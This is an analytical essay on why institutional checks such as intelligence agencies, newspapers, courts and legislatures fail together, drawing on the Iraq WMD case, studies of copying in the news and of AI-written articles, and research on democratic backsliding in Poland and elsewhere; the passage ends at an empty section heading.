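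Several people were right about important parts of the case before the war. The Energy Department's nuclear experts doubted that the tubes were for centrifuges. But the department still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, even though that judgment depended mainly on the tubes, according to a WMD Commission finding quoted in OnTheIssues' *Report of the Commission on Intelligence on WMDs* (2005). Among the agencies that weighed all the evidence, only the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the nuclear judgment as a whole. None of these agencies seriously questioned whether Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

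Much of this dissent disappeared before it reached the public. Three days after the agencies finished the classified estimate, they released an unclassified white paper. Officials had deleted "we judge" and "we assess" from key sentences, which turned opinions into statements of fact. They did not name the Energy Department as a dissenter, and they removed the Air Force's objection that Iraq's small drones were mainly for reconnaissance. The two were the government's leading experts on the tubes and the drones, respectively. One official said that "we" made no sense in a paper that might appear without a named author, and others said they worried that publishing the dissent on the tubes would give Iraq a cover story. Ordinary editing and security habits were enough to hide the disagreement, whether or not anyone intended to hide it.

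In autumn 2002, Jonathan Landay and Warren Strobel of the newspaper chain Knight Ridder reported that intelligence officials doubted the administration's case. The two reporters relied heavily on mid-level officials, while reporters at larger papers had better access to senior ones. Knight Ridder owned about thirty newspapers, but none in Washington or New York. Other newsrooms often follow a few leading papers, and they largely ignored the stories.

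Television viewers heard plenty of dissent, but mostly from foreigners. *Whose Views Made the News* (Hayes and Guardino, 2010) examined all 1,434 evening news stories about Iraq on ABC, CBS and NBC in the eight months before the invasion. Bush administration officials were the most frequent sources, and opposition Democrats and antiwar groups were barely heard. An earlier version of the study, described in Good Authority's *Was There Bias in Media Coverage of the March to War* (2008), covered 908 stories on ABC and CBS, in which 34% of quotes supported the war and 30% opposed it. According to CBS News' *Selling The War, Part CCXVI*, Saddam Hussein and his officials supplied 40% of the antiwar quotes, other foreign sources 17% and UN officials 8%. Few Americans were likely to trust Hussein on the subject, and American critics supplied at most 35% of the antiwar quotes, or about one in ten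 of all quotes.

The media watchdog FAIR found a similar reliance on officials in the two weeks around Powell's speech. Current and former government officials made up 76% of the 393 people who appeared in nightly news stories about Iraq on four networks.

UN inspectors had the best evidence. They returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no sign of biological weapons work at a vaccine institute that American intelligence agencies suspected. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspected nuclear sites, found that the evidence on the ground matched Iraq's explanation that its aluminum tubes were for artillery rockets. The CIA replied that Iraq was fooling the inspectors. On March 7, 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion began, the atomic agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program.

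Calculations of joint failure assume that an abuse gets through only if every check fails. On Iraq, several checks partly worked and the policy went ahead anyway. The State Department's intelligence bureau could add a dissent to the intelligence estimate, Knight Ridder could publish, inspectors could report and a minority in Congress could vote no, but none of them could block the war alone. A majority in either chamber could have withheld its authorization, but to win a majority the dissenters had to persuade people who had mostly heard the other side. Independent checks that can only advise therefore protect the public less than the calculations suggest.

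### Error, pressure or a fair reading of bad evidence?

The inquiries gave different answers about political pressure, partly because they had different tasks. The WMD Commission found that analysts had believed what they told the president and had not distorted the evidence. It even urged policymakers to question analysts harder. But SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States* quotes the commission as saying it had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence.

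The Senate committee found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgments about weapons. Three of its Democrats, Jay Rockefeller, Carl Levin and Richard Durbin, disagreed in a statement attached to the same report. They pointed out that the errors all went in one direction, and that senior officials had publicly declared Iraq guilty before the agencies wrote the estimate. They also cited the CIA's ombudsman, who handles complaints about political interference. He said the administration's "hammering" on Iraq intelligence was harder than any he had seen in 32 years at the agency.

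DW's *Report Clears Blair, Assails British Intelligence* (2004) reported that the Butler Review found no evidence of deliberate distortion in the British dossier, but that Butler thought the government's wish for a document to support its policy had strained the committee that wrote it. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) criticized the Senate and Butler inquiries for blaming analysts and the system instead of political leaders. In its own report, excerpted in *Intelligence Failures* (2004), Carnegie argued that the sudden shift in the October 2002 estimate suggested undue influence but did not prove it.

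The analysts' record on terrorism counts against direct pressure as the main cause. The ombudsman's interviews concerned a paper on Iraq's links to al-Qaeda, and a senior CIA official said the examples of repeated questioning she knew of were about terrorism, not weapons. But the analysts largely stood by their judgments on terrorism and never endorsed the claim that Iraq had helped with the September 11 attacks. They did much worse on weapons, where the committee heard less evidence of pressure. Pressure from Washington also doesn't easily explain why German intelligence believed Iraq had the weapons while the German government opposed the war.

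This doesn't rule out subtler influence. Analysts who already believed Iraq had the weapons needed little persuading, and if any hid their doubts, investigators may have had no evidence of it. Members of Congress faced more obvious pressure because they voted less than four weeks before midterm elections.

The agencies had bad evidence, but they also misjudged what it showed. Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, called the weapons assessments unreasonable as well as wrong, according to AP's *Senate report*. The committee said analysts could reasonably suspect, given Iraq's history of deception, that it had kept some weapons, but had too little information to state this as fact. On the tubes, two of the four agencies that weighed the evidence reached a better answer, so the error was avoidable. On chemical and biological weapons there was almost no dissent. More analysts reading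 the same files would probably have made the same mistake, so the agencies needed new evidence from inside Iraq more than another opinion.

The record suggests that the checks failed more because of shared error than shared pressure. Analysts started from the same assumption and relied on the same few sources, while politics and fear made it easier for others to accept the analysts' certainty.

### How long correction took

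The errors came to light mostly through the search of Iraq. According to *What the Butler said* (Pullinger, 2004), British intelligence withdrew reports in July 2003 from a new source who had reassured the dossier's drafters in September 2002. Kay resigned in January 2004 and told the Senate that almost everyone had been wrong about the weapons. Within a week of his testimony, Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair both agreed to inquiries. The New York Times published its editors' note that May, 14 months after the invasion, and the first Senate report and the Butler Review followed in July.

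Hennessy, in *Issues of Evidence*, stresses that unforeseen events, rather than any voluntary openness by Blair's government, led to Britain's inquiries. These events included the suicide of David Kelly, a government weapons expert who had spoken to a journalist about the dossier. In Washington, the Heritage Foundation noted that the Senate committee had not examined its own prewar oversight.

The committee left the most politically sensitive question, whether officials' public statements had matched the intelligence, for its final reports on prewar intelligence. It published them in June 2008, more than five years after the invasion and after Democrats had regained the Senate. Rockefeller, by then the committee's chairman, said the administration had repeatedly presented unsubstantiated intelligence as fact, according to FAS's *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*. UN inspectors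 had been gathering the kind of evidence that eventually settled whether Iraq had the weapons, but they left the country on March 18, 2003, because the invasion was about to begin.

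## How alike is news coverage already, and has AI changed it?

American newspapers relied on many of the same sources about Iraq's weapons, so they made many of the same mistakes. Newspapers ordinarily share sources, and this matters for the press as a check because one newspaper is often enough to expose an abuse. Suppose 15 newspapers each have a 20% chance of uncovering one. If they work independently, all 15 miss it only 3.5% of the time. If they all reprint two news agencies, each with the same 20% chance, all 15 miss it 64% of the time.

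Other checks depend on the news. Legislators open inquiries after reading about a scandal, and auditors follow up on published complaints. A story that every newsroom misses may therefore never reach a committee or an audit office.

### Why newsrooms converge

Reporters who follow the same events tend to write the same story. Timothy Crouse popularized the term "pack journalism" in *The Boys on the Bus* (1973), his book about the reporters who covered the 1972 US presidential campaign. They traveled together, heard the same speeches and read the same handouts. Some asked Walter Mears of the Associated Press how he was opening his story, because their editors would ask why their version differed from the agency's.

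Pablo Boczkowski, a communications scholar, found that Argentina's leading print newspapers grew more alike over a decade, partly because newspaper websites had begun to publish stories during the day, so editors no longer had to wait until morning to see what their rivals had. The websites also grew more alike as each day went on.

Nieman Lab's *The news we get is McDonald’s* (2010) describes how the newsrooms imitated each other. The papers had one employee monitor rival websites, radio transcripts and news feeds all day and message colleagues about anything new. Reporters had to produce six to eight stories a day, which left little time for their own inquiries. Editors had to explain missing a rival's story but not repeating one. In a review of Boczkowski's book *News at Work*, Weiss (2011) notes that the overlap was in hard news, the urgent reporting that includes politics. The stories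 journalists chose to feature also overlapped more than those readers clicked on, so readers' tastes don't explain the imitation.

Financial pressure also makes coverage more alike. A newsroom that cuts staff but publishes as much as before relies more on press releases and agency copy, which its competitors receive too. Publishers that buy rival papers can save more by merging newsrooms or running one article in several titles. In April 2020, for example, one Clarín story about Argentina's president appeared almost unchanged in 102 outlets around the country.

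### How much text newsrooms share

*The Production of Information in an Online World* (Cagé, Hervé and Viaud, 2017) measured copying across almost the whole French news industry. The study covered about 2.5 million articles and agency dispatches that 86 news organizations put online in 2013. Software grouped articles about the same event, then looked for passages of at least 100 characters that had appeared in an earlier article on that event. Only 32.6% of the text in these groups was original. Half of the articles were less than about 14% original.

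These figures cover only events that were the subject of more than ten articles from at least two outlets. Two-thirds of the articles were not about such events, and many of those were local news, one-off reports or opinion pieces. The articles that were about such events made up 40% of all the text. Even if everything else was original, copied passages would account for about 27% of what French outlets published. The true share is probably higher, because the software could not detect paraphrase.

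Much of the copied text came from news agencies, whose customers pay for the right to reprint it. Agence France-Presse covered nearly 95% of the events. Not counting the agencies, outlets copied an average of 16% of an article from competitors and rarely named them. A quarter of the time, a second outlet published within about four minutes of the first, which left almost no time to check a claim independently.

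Cagé and colleagues sorted the events by hand and found that 84.5% began with information that was already public, either announcements by governments, police, companies and other organizations or news of sport and culture. Only 1.3%, about 330 events in the year, came from investigative reporting. Most of the copying therefore concerns news that nobody was trying to hide, rather than the investigations through which newspapers most directly act as a check.

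Some of this sameness comes from accurate reporting. Independent reporters at the same press conference should quote the same minister, and every newspaper should report the same election result. A null model for news would have to estimate how much agreement the events themselves produce, which is much harder than counting copied characters.

Copying can strengthen the press as a check. When Le Monde revealed American spying in October 2013, other outlets could carry the story to people who never read Le Monde. The Knight Ridder reporters who doubted the case for war in Iraq lacked that help, because most of their rivals didn't follow them. Beckers, Masini and colleagues (2017) add in *Are newspapers' news stories becoming more alike?* that people find it easier to debate public affairs when they have read about the same events.

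Original reporting also attracts readers. In the French data, an article that was 50 percentage points more original received about 40% more shares on Facebook. Cagé and colleagues estimate that original text drew between 45% and 61% of online readership, although it made up only about a third of the text. This gives publishers a reason to differ from their competitors, though revenue from the added readers may not cover the high cost of investigations.

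### Were newspapers becoming more alike before AI?

The Argentine papers became more alike, but papers in several other countries did not. *Telling a Different Story* compared 6 million articles published between 2000 and 2019 by 12 newspapers in Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Britain. For each day, software matched the most similar articles in competing papers, as a sign that they covered the same topic, and then compared how positive or negative their language was. Neither topics nor tone became more uniform in any of the four countries, and if anything, the papers became slightly less alike.

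Beckers and colleagues found a similar result when they coded one week of news from Flemish newspapers in each of 1983, 1993, 2003 and 2013. The papers did not become more alike overall, even though takeovers reduced seven independent publishers to three groups. But papers with the same owner resembled each other more than papers with different owners.

These results don't contradict the French ones, because copying can stay at a high level without rising. The four-country comparison also used a left-leaning broadsheet, a right-leaning broadsheet and a popular paper in each country, and those papers have the most reason to differ from one another. The results might be different for small papers that depend on agency copy. *Telling a Different Story* cites a Swiss study that did find declining variety and growing dependence on the same external sources.

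### Different slants on the same facts

Two newspapers can be alike in the topics they cover, the facts they report or their political slant, and being alike in one way doesn't make them alike in the others. A conservative and a liberal paper may attack each other daily while printing the same news agency's account of a budget vote. If both also ignore a report on missing defense funds, readers won't learn about the money from either paper, however much the two argue.

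*What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) measured the slant of 433 American daily newspapers by comparing their language with speeches in Congress. In 2005, congressional Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. A newspaper whose news pages favored phrases like "death tax" scored as more Republican.

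The politics of a newspaper's potential readers explained about 20% of the differences in slant. The owner's identity explained about 4%, too little to distinguish from chance. Newspapers with the same owner still differed in slant when their readers' politics differed, and the average newspaper's slant was close to the most profitable one. So publishers who want to sell newspapers in both Republican and Democratic towns have a reason to keep some variety. That reason weakens when readers everywhere want the same thing, as many Americans did after September 11.

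Gentzkow and Shapiro left out Associated Press articles because some papers did not archive them. Their results therefore cover only the text that papers wrote themselves, not the facts they shared through the agency. Differences in slant can still help expose abuses, since a paper whose readers dislike the president has more reason to look for his failures. But they are a poor substitute for separate reporting when every paper depends on the same source.

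### When one owner changes many newsrooms

The evidence of owners' influence is clearer in local television. Sinclair Broadcast Group produces some political segments centrally and requires its stations across the United States to air them. In September 2017 it bought 14 more stations from the Bonten Media Group. Compared with rivals in the same markets, those stations increased national politics' share of news time by about three percentage points, or roughly a quarter of the average level. Most of that time came from local politics. The acquired stations' language also moved to the right by about one standard deviation, a typical gap between a station and the national average.

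Viewers' tastes are unlikely to explain the change, because rivals serving the same viewers did not change in the same way. In this case of central steering, a single company's decision changed what several newsrooms covered and how they described it, without any use of AI.

Each large owner can change coverage at many stations at once, but they don't all change it the way Sinclair does. *Media Consolidation* (Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues, 2024) examined 216 acquisitions by Sinclair, Nexstar and Gray, which together control 40% of the American stations that produce local news. Sinclair cut coverage of local events and politicians by about 10%, Nexstar increased it by a similar amount, and Gray made no significant difference.

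Audiences did little to restrain the owners. Martin and colleagues found no significant loss of viewers after Sinclair took over and changed the news. They also found no significant effect on whether people knew who represented them in Congress. One likely reason is that viewers could still learn about local politics from a station Sinclair had not bought. Most markets have several stations with newscasts, and federal rules generally stop a company from owning more than one of the top four. Those rules would not provide the same protection if all four stations relied on the same AI tool.

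### Where newspapers use AI

In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) used a program that detects AI-written text to check 186,507 articles published by 1,528 American newspapers between June and September 2025. The program flagged about 5% of the articles as fully AI-generated and 4% as a mixture of human and AI writing, for a total of 9.1%. Adoption has probably grown since then. *Echoes of Automation* (2025), a study of more than 40,000 articles from 2020 to 2024, found that fully AI-generated articles became ten times as common at local outlets after ChatGPT's release, while major outlets changed least.

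AI writing was concentrated in smaller papers and less sensitive subjects. The detector flagged 9.3% of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000, compared with 1.7% at larger ones. It flagged articles on weather and on science and technology most often, and those on war and crime much less. Rates also varied widely by owner, from above 15% at Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media to below 1% at Hearst. A chain that adopts AI may be changing many newsrooms through the same kind of decision Sinclair made.

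The opinion pages of the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal are an exception to the pattern at large papers. The detector flagged 4.5% of their opinion articles but 0.7% of their news articles. Guest contributors, including US senators and governors, wrote many of the flagged pieces. AI tools may therefore already be shaping both politicians' arguments and the debate on newspapers' opinion pages. But the detector can't show which model a writer used, or whether the model changed the argument or just the prose.

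Accuracy is a more immediate concern. Russell and colleagues found false or unsupported claims in 41% of the AI-generated articles they checked, about eight times the rate in human-written ones. Such errors make each newspaper less reliable, but newspapers fail together only if they publish the same false claims. Neither Russell and colleagues nor *Echoes of Automation* measured how similar articles were across newspapers, so their figures show how much AI is used but not whether it makes coverage more alike.

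Detectors also miss AI use that leaves no trace in the wording. A reporter may ask a model to find experts, summarize a long document or suggest an angle, then write every sentence themselves. Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, interviewed 16 media professionals in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region about such uses. The interviewees expected that if AI tailored articles to audiences, it would narrow what those audiences saw. But when AI tools returned a narrow range of sources for their own research, most considered this a technical fault that better prompts or newer models would fix.

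An editor who approves the finished article can't see which sources the AI tool left out. If many reporters use tools with similar gaps, several papers could miss the same people and documents. But reporters also set up their tools differently, which might make coverage more varied. Sixteen interviews can raise the possibility of shared gaps but can't show which effect is larger.

### Has AI changed how alike the news is?

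*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared the opening paragraphs of New York Times articles from late 2023 and early 2025 and found almost no change in the variety of grammar and word types. Newer AI models, however, wrote less varied news prose than older ones.

This is weak evidence that AI has had no effect. Both samples come from after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the Times is one of the large papers where AI-written news is rare. Variety within the Times is also a poor measure of whether it has become more like other papers.

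Johansen and Baumann (2025), in *Imitating AI agents increase diversity in homogeneous information environments*, tested what could happen if AI rewrote much more of the news. They took all 104,761 news articles published online in Denmark in 2022, replaced some with versions that AI models had rewritten from existing coverage, and measured how similar articles on the same topic were. The full collection included many articles based on news agency copy, and its original articles had an average similarity of 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match. AI rewriting made coverage in this collection more varied.

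When Johansen and Baumann removed the articles that used agency copy, the remaining human articles were more varied, with an average similarity of 0.70. Rewriting one article at a time now made coverage more alike, while combining several articles into one made it less alike.

In both collections, though, the AI versions lost many more names and numbers than they added. Combining several articles varied the wording most but lost more of these details than rewriting just one, so a reader could find ten differently worded articles and still learn less than from one agency dispatch.

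AI rewriting would also hide copying. The French software counted only passages that matched word for word, so a newsroom that asked a model to paraphrase its rivals would appear more original without doing any reporting. To measure AI's effect on newspapers as a check on power, researchers would have to trace where the facts came from as well as compare the wording.

Differences in text length can also distort word comparisons. In August 2026 a researcher reported that conservative Reddit users had begun writing more alike after ChatGPT's release. He withdrew the finding three months later. Liu (2026), in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact*, explains that his similarity measure rose and fell with the length of the comments. When he reanalyzed about 6 million comments and compared only those of similar length, the effect disappeared. The same problem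 could also affect news studies, since some models in the Danish simulation wrote longer articles than journalists did.

The one real change Liu found was that comments from the left and the right grew more similar between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Researchers who compared newspapers from only 2019 and 2025 could likewise mistake a change people had already made for an effect of AI.

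AI assistants that answer questions about the news could narrow what people learn even if newspapers stay as varied as they are now. A search engine lists articles from several outlets, so readers can see that other accounts exist. An assistant combines its sources into one answer, which makes omissions harder to notice, as Yu and colleagues point out. In a Pew Research Center survey that Russell and colleagues cite, 49% of Americans who get news from AI assistants said they had come across inaccurate information there. That figure doesn't show how varied the sources are, because an assistant could get every fact right while drawing on the same few outlets for millions of people.

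## When democracy erodes, do courts, media and legislatures fall together or in turn?

A newsroom that copies its rivals can still choose to investigate, and a legislature that shields its own party's president can change hands at the next election. Democratic backsliding, in which a government weakens the institutions that keep a country democratic, gradually removes these chances to correct failures. The leaders responsible usually first won power in a fair election. Their government then becomes the common cause of failure in the courts, the press and the legislature.

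Political scientists group these institutions by the kind of accountability they impose on a government. Horizontal accountability means answering to other parts of the state, such as courts and legislatures, diagonal accountability to the media and civil society, and vertical accountability to voters, through elections and competing parties.

Leaders weaken horizontal accountability by appointing loyal judges, ignoring rulings or blocking parliamentary inquiries. They weaken diagonal accountability by harassing journalists, taking over public broadcasters and restricting campaign groups. They weaken vertical accountability by packing the election commission, keeping opponents off the ballot or making it harder to register to vote.

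### Which kind of accountability falls first?

Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization*, looked for a usual order in which institutions decline. They used data from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg in which thousands of experts score countries on specific questions. They studied all 69 completed periods of substantial decline that began in democracies between 1900 and 2021. Democracy broke down in 62 of them.

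Sato and colleagues compared 31 indicators two at a time, each on a scale from 0 to 4. Suppose a country in decline scores 2 for the independence of its high court and 3 for the fairness of its elections. If elections score higher than the court in more than half of all observations, the researchers infer that the court usually falls first. Each indicator's sequence score is the number of indicators that usually score higher than it minus the number that usually score lower, so a high sequence score means an early fall. The researchers merged observations in which nothing had changed, so their results show the order of the steps but not whether a month or a decade separates them.

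When democracy eroded, checks by courts and legislatures (horizontal accountability) tended to weaken first, then checks by the media and civil society (diagonal accountability), and finally checks by voters through elections (vertical accountability). The media, academics and civil society tended to lose ground earlier in countries with more experience of democracy. Courts lost their independence earlier in declines since 1994 than in previous ones.

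The order was much the same whether democracy broke down or survived. However, oversight of the executive, investigations by the legislature and the autonomy of the election commission fell relatively early where democracy broke down. These early declines could be useful warning signs, but seven survivors are too few to be sure of this. The 2025 revision, *How Autocratization Unfolds*, covers 63 episodes from 1900 to 2022. It finds the same overall order, which is again similar for survivors and breakdowns. It also finds that diagonal accountability has tended to fall later in the order since the 1990s than before.

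Because the method infers timing from levels, an indicator that was already low before the decline began will look as if it fell early. The table shows a few of the 31 indicators, with average scores for all episodes and sequence scores for those that ended in breakdown.

| Indicator | Kind of accountability | Average score (0 to 4) | Sequence score (high = early fall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight of the executive | Horizontal | 2.06 | 23 |
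| Harassment of journalists | Diagonal | 2.13 | 22 |
| High court independence | Horizontal | 2.37 | 14 |
| Media bias | Diagonal | 2.99 | 0 |
| Free and fair elections | Vertical | 3.29 | −11 |
| Right to vote | Vertical | 3.95 | −24 |

Across all 31 indicators, the correlation between the average score and the sequence score is −0.99. Some of this correlation is inevitable, because a check that falls early spends longer at a low level. But the right to vote averages 3.95 out of 4, which suggests that governments rarely took it away at all, not that they took it away last. The results are good evidence that elections hold up better than courts or the press during a decline, but much weaker evidence that courts fall before the press.

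*Patterns of democratic backsliding in third-wave democracies* (2022) points to a different order. It follows 79 countries that became democratic from 1974 onward and records when three kinds of accountability came under attack: the media and civil society, courts and legislatures, and the electoral process. Governments usually attacked the media and civil society first. Courts and legislatures were more resilient, but where they deteriorated, the electoral process often did too. The pattern varied widely. In one group of eight countries, almost all the damage was to the media and civil society, while in Serbia all three kinds of accountability deteriorated at nearly the same time from 2012.

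*Eroding Regimes* may explain some of the disagreement, because it finds two separate paths of erosion. On one, governments repress speech, the media and civil liberties. On the other, the executive gains power at the expense of the courts and the legislature. A country on the second path could lose its courts and legislature together while its newspapers still publish freely.

### How can a decline in stages be correlated?

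Suppose 20 of 100 democracies elect a government determined to weaken the checks on its power. In each of those 20, the courts lose their independence after one year and the media after three. After a decade, those 20 countries have lost both and the other 80 have lost neither, so the correlation between the two failures is 1. But no country lost both in the same year. The correlation therefore depends on the length of the period in which two failures count as happening together.

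The time between one check failing and the next protects the public if opponents can use it to stop the government. Suppose they have a 20% chance of doing so each year, perhaps by winning an election or splitting the ruling party. A government that needs six years to disable every check would succeed 26% of the time, compared with 80% for one that needs only a year.

A government probably becomes harder to stop as it captures more courts and broadcasters. Each small step in a slow takeover may also provoke less resistance than a coup would.

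In the 69 episodes that Sato and colleagues studied, the median decline lasted four years, and democracy survived in only about one in ten. That survival rate is a poor guide to how often people can stop an elected government from eroding democracy, because the episodes include military coups and the German invasions of Norway, Denmark and the Netherlands in 1940, when opponents had little time to organize. In 19 episodes, the decline began and ended within the same calendar year or two consecutive years.

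### Poland, 2015 to 2023

Poland's Law and Justice party won majorities in both houses of parliament in October 2015, and its government took office on November 16. President Andrzej Duda was an ally. Party loyalty therefore made parliament a weak check from the start, just as it weakens the US Congress under unified government.

Poland's government moved against public television within weeks of moving against the Constitutional Tribunal, which can strike down laws. In October 2015, the outgoing parliament had elected five new judges to the Tribunal, two of them to seats that were not yet vacant. President Duda refused to swear in any of the five, and on December 2 the new Law and Justice majority elected five judges of its own. At the end of December, parliament passed a law that let a minister appoint the heads of the public broadcasters. By January 8, 2016, a former Law and Justice politician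 was running public television.

The Tribunal held out longer. In March 2016 it struck down a law that would have made it much harder for the judges to rule against the government. The government refused to publish the judgment. When the Tribunal president's term ended that December, Duda appointed a successor friendlier to the government. The same month, opposition members occupied the main chamber of parliament, and the majority passed the budget in a side hall.

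The Supreme Court took longer still. After large protests in July 2017, Duda vetoed two of three bills on the courts, but parliament passed revised versions in December. A law that forced older Supreme Court judges to retire took effect in July 2018. The European Union's Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend it that October, and the judges returned. Duda could not appoint a new head of the court until 2020, when the previous head's term ended.

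Poland's Law and Justice government never controlled every check on its power. Opposition parties won the Senate in 2019. In December 2021, President Duda vetoed a law that would have forced the American owner of TVN, a private broadcaster critical of the government, to sell its controlling stake. Voters ended the party's majority in October 2023.

*Patterns of democratic backsliding in third-wave democracies* calls Poland's decline swift and comprehensive. That is a fair description of yearly data, but exact dates show a wider gap between institutions. The government took control of public television in under two months, the Constitutional Tribunal in 13 months, and the leadership of the Supreme Court in four and a half years. In the spring of 2016, Poles who could no longer rely on public television could still watch TVN or turn to the Supreme Court.

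Some of these delays occurred because the government's majority was limited. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, enough to replace the constitution without opposition votes. Poland's Law and Justice party never had that many seats, so it had to work around the constitution and wait for some officials' terms to end.

### Which acts of resistance went with survival?

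Polish judges, protesters and a European court all slowed the government at different times. *Unity makes strength* (Panzano and Tomini, 2026) tested whether such combinations matter beyond Poland. It examined 69 declines that began in democracies between 2000 and 2023, a different set from the one Sato and colleagues used. It used monthly records of events to identify resistance by state institutions, opposition parties or dissenters in the ruling party, protesters and foreign actors, then looked for combinations that were consistently present where democracy survived.

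The two combinations that most reliably went with democratic survival both included nonviolent protest and resistance by institutions such as courts. One also included resistance by political parties, and the other included foreign pressure. Some democracies survived with only one kind of resistance, but this depended more on the country. Others survived without such resistance.

Studies of fewer countries disagree about which kind of resistance works best. In their review of this research, Panzano and Tomini report that Laura Gamboa found action through institutions most effective in the cases she studied. Murat Somer and colleagues argue that political parties may do better once backsliding is advanced, because a polarized public may see unelected judges as illegitimate. Matthew Cleary and Aykut Öztürk stress the value of staying in parliament and contesting elections, citing Bolivia and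 Ecuador as democracies that survived. But Sato and colleagues count Bolivia as a democracy that broke down.

If combinations work best, checks may succeed together as well as fail together. A court ruling gives protesters something specific to defend, and large protests make the ruling harder to ignore. But the association doesn't prove that resistance saved these democracies, because people also find it easier to resist when courts are still independent and the police don't shoot at protesters.

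### Do experts' scores exaggerate the correlation?

To measure how closely checks decline together during backsliding, researchers would need to correlate scores for courts, media and legislatures over time within each country. Sato and colleagues do not report such correlations. *Patterns of democratic backsliding in third-wave democracies* comes closer, and describes the three kinds of accountability as "closely entangled". But its correlations measure whether countries with similar histories on one kind of accountability also have similar histories on the others, not how often a country's courts and media decline in the same year.

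A within-country correlation based on V-Dem data would also depend on how experts judge each country. An expert who has come to see a country as authoritarian may mark down its courts, press and parliament together, even if one of them still works well. This halo effect would make checks appear to fail together more than they do.

The best-known challenge to experts' scores, Little and Meng's *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, argues for a different bias, that heavy news coverage of backsliding may have made experts harsher about countries everywhere. Using facts that require less judgment, Little and Meng found little sign of a global decline over the past decade. Ruling parties were still losing elections about as often as before. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders who faced a term limit tried to evade it in 60 of 234 cases, with no clear trend. Governments jailed more journalists, but fewer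 were murdered. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* also finds that the average level of democracy fell modestly at most.

Little and Meng accept that backsliding has happened in particular countries, including Hungary and Venezuela, and note in their later reply, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, that both sides agree on this. Their challenge therefore counts more against claims of a worldwide trend than against the claim that one government can weaken several checks.

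V-Dem researchers Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues responded in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that easily counted facts miss the subtler methods modern leaders use. If experts had simply become gloomier, scores should have fallen fairly evenly across countries, but only 32 countries clearly declined between 2012 and 2022, while 11 improved and more than 100 showed no significant change. Experts can also revise their old scores, but less than 1.4% had done so for any variable since 2019, with no consistent shift toward pessimism. Knutsen and colleagues conceded, however, that their statistical model probably couldn't correct the scores if all of a country's experts became stricter at the same time.

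They also found that in countries that declined, scores for free expression, censorship and the treatment of civil society fell most often, and scores for elections least often. A very strong halo effect would have lowered all these scores together, but a weaker one could still inflate the correlation between courts and media.

In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (2025), Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues then ran an experiment with 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom thought democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. About half answered a question about the global trend before rating their own country's trend, and the rest answered in the opposite order. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower means a steeper decline, those asked about the world first rated their country's trend at 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Answering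 the global question first did make experts significantly less positive about their country's restaurants.

The experiment tested whether views of the world affect views of a country, but it didn't test whether views of a country affect scores for its courts. Another part of the study offers more direct evidence. Experts with the most positive view of their country's trend scored changes in its democracy indicators 0.16 higher, on a scale from −1 to 1, than those with the most negative view. This modest difference doesn't prove bias, because an expert's overall view may sum up what they know about the courts and the press. A halo effect remains possible because the same people often rate several institutions; experts in the sample had coded nearly eight of the 15 topics on average.

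Later events can also affect how experts score the past. *Hindsight bias in expert surveys* finds that V-Dem experts disagree more about the periods just before democratic crises. If some experts see warning signs only because they know what came next, they may date the decline of several checks too early, which would make it harder to tell the order in which those checks declined.

V-Dem publishes each expert's scores, so researchers could test for a halo effect directly. They could check whether court and media scores correlate more strongly when they come from the same expert than when they come from different experts. If the same-expert correlation were much higher, part of it would probably be a halo effect. *Chains in Episodes of Democratization* (Morrison, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for finding long patterns of simultaneous change across many indicators. The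 paper applies it to countries that were becoming freer, but it might also show which checks decline together.

Records of dated events avoid much of this problem. The date a government replaced a broadcaster's director, for example, doesn't depend on anyone's general impression of the country. A guide from Democratic Erosion (2025) recommends event data for tracking erosion and resistance in detail, although such data are harder to compare between countries.

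Without AI, the failures of courts, media and legislatures during backsliding are probably strongly correlated over years and less so over months. Evidence from many countries supports the correlation over years, though a halo effect may exaggerate it. The weaker correlation over months is less certain, because yearly scores can't show it and the evidence comes from cases where events can be dated, such as Poland. The effective number of checks therefore falls as backsliding continues. An independent court or a critical broadcaster may still challenge an abuse in the government's first year, but several years later both may be gone.

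## How do checks that are silent together start to speak again?

After years of democratic backsliding, a country's judges, editors and civil servants may all keep quiet about abuses that many of them privately oppose. Such silence can last for decades and then end within days. How it ends depends on why people kept quiet. Some are afraid, while others trust the judgment of those who acted before them. Officials who rely on AI could also be silent because they never formed a view of their own.

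### Hiding what one thinks

Preference falsification means publicly expressing a view you don't hold because of social or political pressure. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) describes people who weigh the rewards and punishments for their public stance against the discomfort of betraying their own beliefs. They ignore how their stance affects the country, because one person's stance rarely changes the outcome. Opposing the government becomes more attractive as more people do it openly, so each silent person gives the others a reason to stay silent, and the government appears to have more support than it does.

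In Iran, for example, some senior bureaucrats disliked the shah's lavish celebrations of 2,500 years of monarchy but criticized them only among family and close friends. Such caution misled well-informed observers. In September 1977, 16 months before the shah fled the country, a CIA study concluded that his position was very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted in spring 1978 that it would succeed.

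### How one person can stop a movement

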